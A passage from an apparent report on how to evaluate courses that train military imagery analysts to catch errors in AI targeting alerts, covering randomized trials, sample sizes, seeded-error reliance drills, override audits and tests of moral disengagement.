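To find out whether a course causes an improvement, an army has to choose at random who takes it. The West Point comparison was not randomized, and the trials with AI-trained doctors had no untrained group. An army can randomize without denying anyone training by drawing lots for who takes the course now and who takes it in seven months. Meanwhile, the waiting group should spend the same number of hours on ordinary picture reading, or any gain might come from the extra practice alone. Analysts who sit together will pass on what they learn, so the army may need to draw lots between whole units.

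Both groups then take the same test, and whoever marks it should not know which group an analyst is in. The test should include wrong alerts, right alerts and launchers that triggered no alert. Some of the right alerts should look odd, so that analysts cannot do well by rejecting anything unusual. In some cases the analyst answers before seeing the advice, so that evaluators can calculate both reliance measures. In others the box is there from the start, as it is on a real shift. The pace also has to match a real shift, because an analyst with five minutes per picture may catch errors that nobody would catch in 20 seconds.

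A study of airport screeners offers a model for testing analysts on unfamiliar cases. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, 124 professional screeners looked at 128 X-ray images of bags. Half of the bags contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or explosive material, and none of these objects came from the airport's training system. A valley trial can go further by including a whole kind of failure that the course left out, as the sample programme's final exercise does.

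That study is also strong because its participants were working screeners. Twenty of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used novices, and about a third simulated the AI. Results from such experiments may not hold for an analyst with ten years of experience who uses a real detector.

The test should record both what analysts noticed and what they clicked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which requires people to detect signs of trouble, from intervention, which requires the opportunity and resources to act. If analysts spot the irrigation pipe but confirm the alert anyway because an officer is waiting, more lessons on recognizing pipe will not help.

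Finally, everyone takes a second test with new pictures six months later, before the waiting group starts the course, because after that there is no untrained group for comparison.

### How many decisions the trial needs

Suppose untrained analysts follow wrong advice 18% of the time, and the course is meant to halve that to 9%. This is close to the difference between the civilians and the West Point cadets. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

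wrong-advice decisions per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. With 0.18 and 0.09, the answer is about 220 decisions per group.

Only wrong alerts count towards that total. If 40% of the test alerts are wrong, each group has to judge about 550 alerts. At a realistic 2%, the number rises to about 11,000, so a trial almost has to use an inflated error rate.

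The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, and 20 decisions by one analyst are not. A careless analyst will get many of them wrong and a careful one very few. To allow for this, multiply the number of decisions by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong-advice decisions each analyst makes and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how alike one person's decisions are. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.1, which is a guess, the multiplier is 2.9. The trial then needs about 640 decisions per group, or 32 or 33 analysts. Showing each analyst more pictures helps only up to a point. With ρ at 0.1, a trial with fewer than 23 analysts per group could not reach the target even if they judged pictures for ever.

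The ten valley analysts therefore can't test their own course. Several units would have to pool their analysts, or the school that trains them would have to run the trial.

Side effects, such as analysts rejecting more correct alerts, may be harder to detect than the benefit. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of correct alerts rejected would take about 680 independent decisions on correct alerts per group, but 550 alerts would include only about 330 correct ones. A trial that finds no significant increase could easily have missed a real one, so evaluators should report how large an increase the results can rule out.

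### Seeded errors and reliance drills

A trial can show that a course worked on average last spring, but not whether the unit is catching errors this month. Airports test their screeners continuously by inserting pictures of guns and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes this system, called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. Screeners who spot a fake object learn immediately that it was a test. Those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

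Checking on the job also matters because people tend to overlook rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. An analyst may therefore perform much better in a trial where 40% of alerts are wrong than when 2% are wrong.

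Seeding might also improve performance by making errors less rare, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* tested seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led people to report more targets that were not there. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, screeners did not find more targets when test cases were inserted than when two people screened every case.

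Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar exercise for AI advice. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse to see whether people follow advice on a problem that they would have solved better alone. It proceeds in five steps:

1. Decide what kind of mistake to introduce.
2. Assess the risk.
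3. Run the drill.
4. Look for any harm that it caused.
5. Correct over-reliance, starting with a simple warning and moving on to a course or a change in procedure if necessary.

Under this definition, if an analyst could not have recognised the pipe truck without the detector, confirming it doesn't count as over-reliance. The unit should therefore test each picture on analysts who see no advice, and use only the pictures that most of them get right.

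Creating the mistakes can be difficult when the adviser is a language model. Hunter and colleagues got one to give a wrong diagnosis by instructing it to mislead the user. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that a newer model refused in all five runs when told to state a falsehood, and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the test. The paper's method now uses ordinary software to insert the errors after the model replies.

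Drills on live systems can cause harm. In 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb on an X-ray machine. The image was a test. According to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*, the screener pressed a button that should have identified it as one, but the button did not respond. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, and arriving flights were at least 90 minutes late.

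The same fault in the valley could kill someone. A seeded error there would put a false label on a real farmer's truck. If an analyst confirmed the label and the software failed to stop it, an officer would receive the truck as a target. A planted site record could do damage much later if somebody forgot to delete it. Hunter and colleagues say that military drills must take place in a training environment, with long sessions to make them realistic. This is surely right for targeting. A unit can replay recorded shifts on a copy of the system that is not connected to the officer's screen, without telling analysts which hours contain errors.

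Analysts may also learn to recognize which errors were seeded. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that fake threats sometimes look unrealistic, which could make threat image projection less effective. A unit can check for this problem by showing people a mixture of real and seeded errors and asking them which ones were seeded. If they do better than chance, analysts may be noticing signs that an error was seeded instead of the error itself.

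Hunter and colleagues add that drills can make people anxious, lead them to reject good advice or push them towards other AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend explaining the purpose after each drill. As in the trial, the unit should mix in correct alerts that look odd and count how many the analyst rejects.

A small unit can learn little about individual analysts from seeded errors. Suppose each valley analyst meets one seeded error a month, and one analyst misses two of the 12 in a year. That analyst's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%, so it would be unfair to discipline them for the two misses. The unit's 120 results together give a usable estimate of its overall miss rate, to within about seven percentage points.

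### Auditing real decisions

An override audit looks at what analysts did with real alerts. The number of alerts they rejected means little by itself, so the auditor has to find out what the vehicles in the alerts actually were.

The auditor draws a random sample of confirmed alerts, rejected alerts and pictures without an alert. Outside readers judge them without seeing the label or the analyst's decision, as in the monthly check for errors that analysts have picked up from the detector. They use later photographs or other intelligence where these exist. With this method, no test item can reach an officer, and the sample covers errors that nobody thought of planting. But the readers can also be wrong, and for many vehicles nobody will ever know the right answer.

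Small audits also reassure people more than they should. If an auditor checks 20 confirmed alerts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. The auditor would have to check 59 alerts without finding an error to show that the rate is below 5%.

### Tests in which the AI can do the work

A work-sample test asks people to do part of the job. If they may use AI, as they would on a shift, the AI may do the task for them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls the resulting problem the AI floor, meaning the chance of passing a task with the best strategy that takes little effort and none of the skill. If the floor is c, and F is the chance that a person can do the human part of the task, then

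chance of passing = c + (1 − c) × F

If a task has a floor of 0.5, half of the people who lack the skill pass anyway. At average difficulty, you need three such tasks to learn as much about a person as you would from one task with no floor.

The valley's final exercise has a similar problem. These are scores on its usual 150 alerts:

| Strategy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 90 (60%) |
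| Reject every alert with a score below 0.8 | 120 (80%) |
| Read the pictures well | 135 (90%) |

An analyst could reach a pass mark of 80% without looking at any of the pictures. The unit therefore has to find out what such shortcuts score on its own test before it sets the mark.

The framework's designers did this in about 700 simulated runs with a current language model and found that many familiar ways of making a task hard had no effect. The model detected conflicting figures in all ten runs, and it corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source. But small changes could affect the results. On one task, adding six facts that made no difference to a human reduced how often the model made a particular mistake from nine runs in ten to four in ten. A unit that tests analysts on a language model's summaries would therefore have to recheck its test after every update to the model.

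One of their remedies is to switch off the AI after people have handed in their work and then ask them about it. They cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code passed every test. In the valley, the instructor could blank the screen after a confirmation and ask which features showed that the tubes were launch tubes. Another is to cap the score after a serious error, so that an analyst who confirms a school as a target fails however well they did on the trucks.

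Of 155 simulated candidates who handed in the AI's answer unchanged, only one passed. This is encouraging, but the candidates were simulated, all the results come from one model, and nobody has yet compared scores with job performance. The designers also work for an institute that is developing the test as a commercial product.

### Whether anyone can measure moral disengagement

Researchers can ask analysts how responsible they feel, or watch what they do. When they ask, they usually have analysts rate how much they agree with statements such as "If the system picks the target, I only process it." These answers are easy to fake. Analysts who have just taken a course on responsibility know what the instructor wants to hear, and may think their next posting depends on saying it. Anonymous surveys reduce this pressure, but they also prevent researchers from comparing a person's answers with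 that person's decisions.

Honest answers can mislead as well, because some of the statements may simply be true.

It may help to compare how responsible analysts feel with how much they contributed. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses signal detection to calculate a person's responsibility for decisions made with an automated aid, and treats the responsibility people feel as a separate quantity. In the valley, an analyst who had stopped 50 farm trucks from going forward and still said "I only label pictures" would be badly underestimating their part. The analyst could fake that statement but not the number of trucks stopped. The gap alone doesn't measure disengagement, because it might reflect modesty or ignorance of the results.

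Behaviour, such as whether trainees mention the child's bicycle beside a launcher, is harder to fake if nobody announces the test. An instructor can also cut the time per alert and see who objects. But an analyst who says nothing may have missed the bicycle, be afraid of the officer or think somebody else will report it. Asking afterwards what was in the picture identifies those who saw the bicycle and said nothing, and a private interview may reveal why. The main comparison should still be between all trained and all untrained analysts, because the course may also affect who notices the bicycle.

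Once analysts hear about the bicycle in this test, they will know to mention it, so the instructor needs a different detail each time. The test also can't show whether analysts speak up out of a feeling of responsibility or professional habit, but the officer gets the same warning either way. A unit can reasonably judge a course by the share of analysts who speak up. It should not base promotions on a questionnaire about their feelings, because that would give every analyst a reason to lie.
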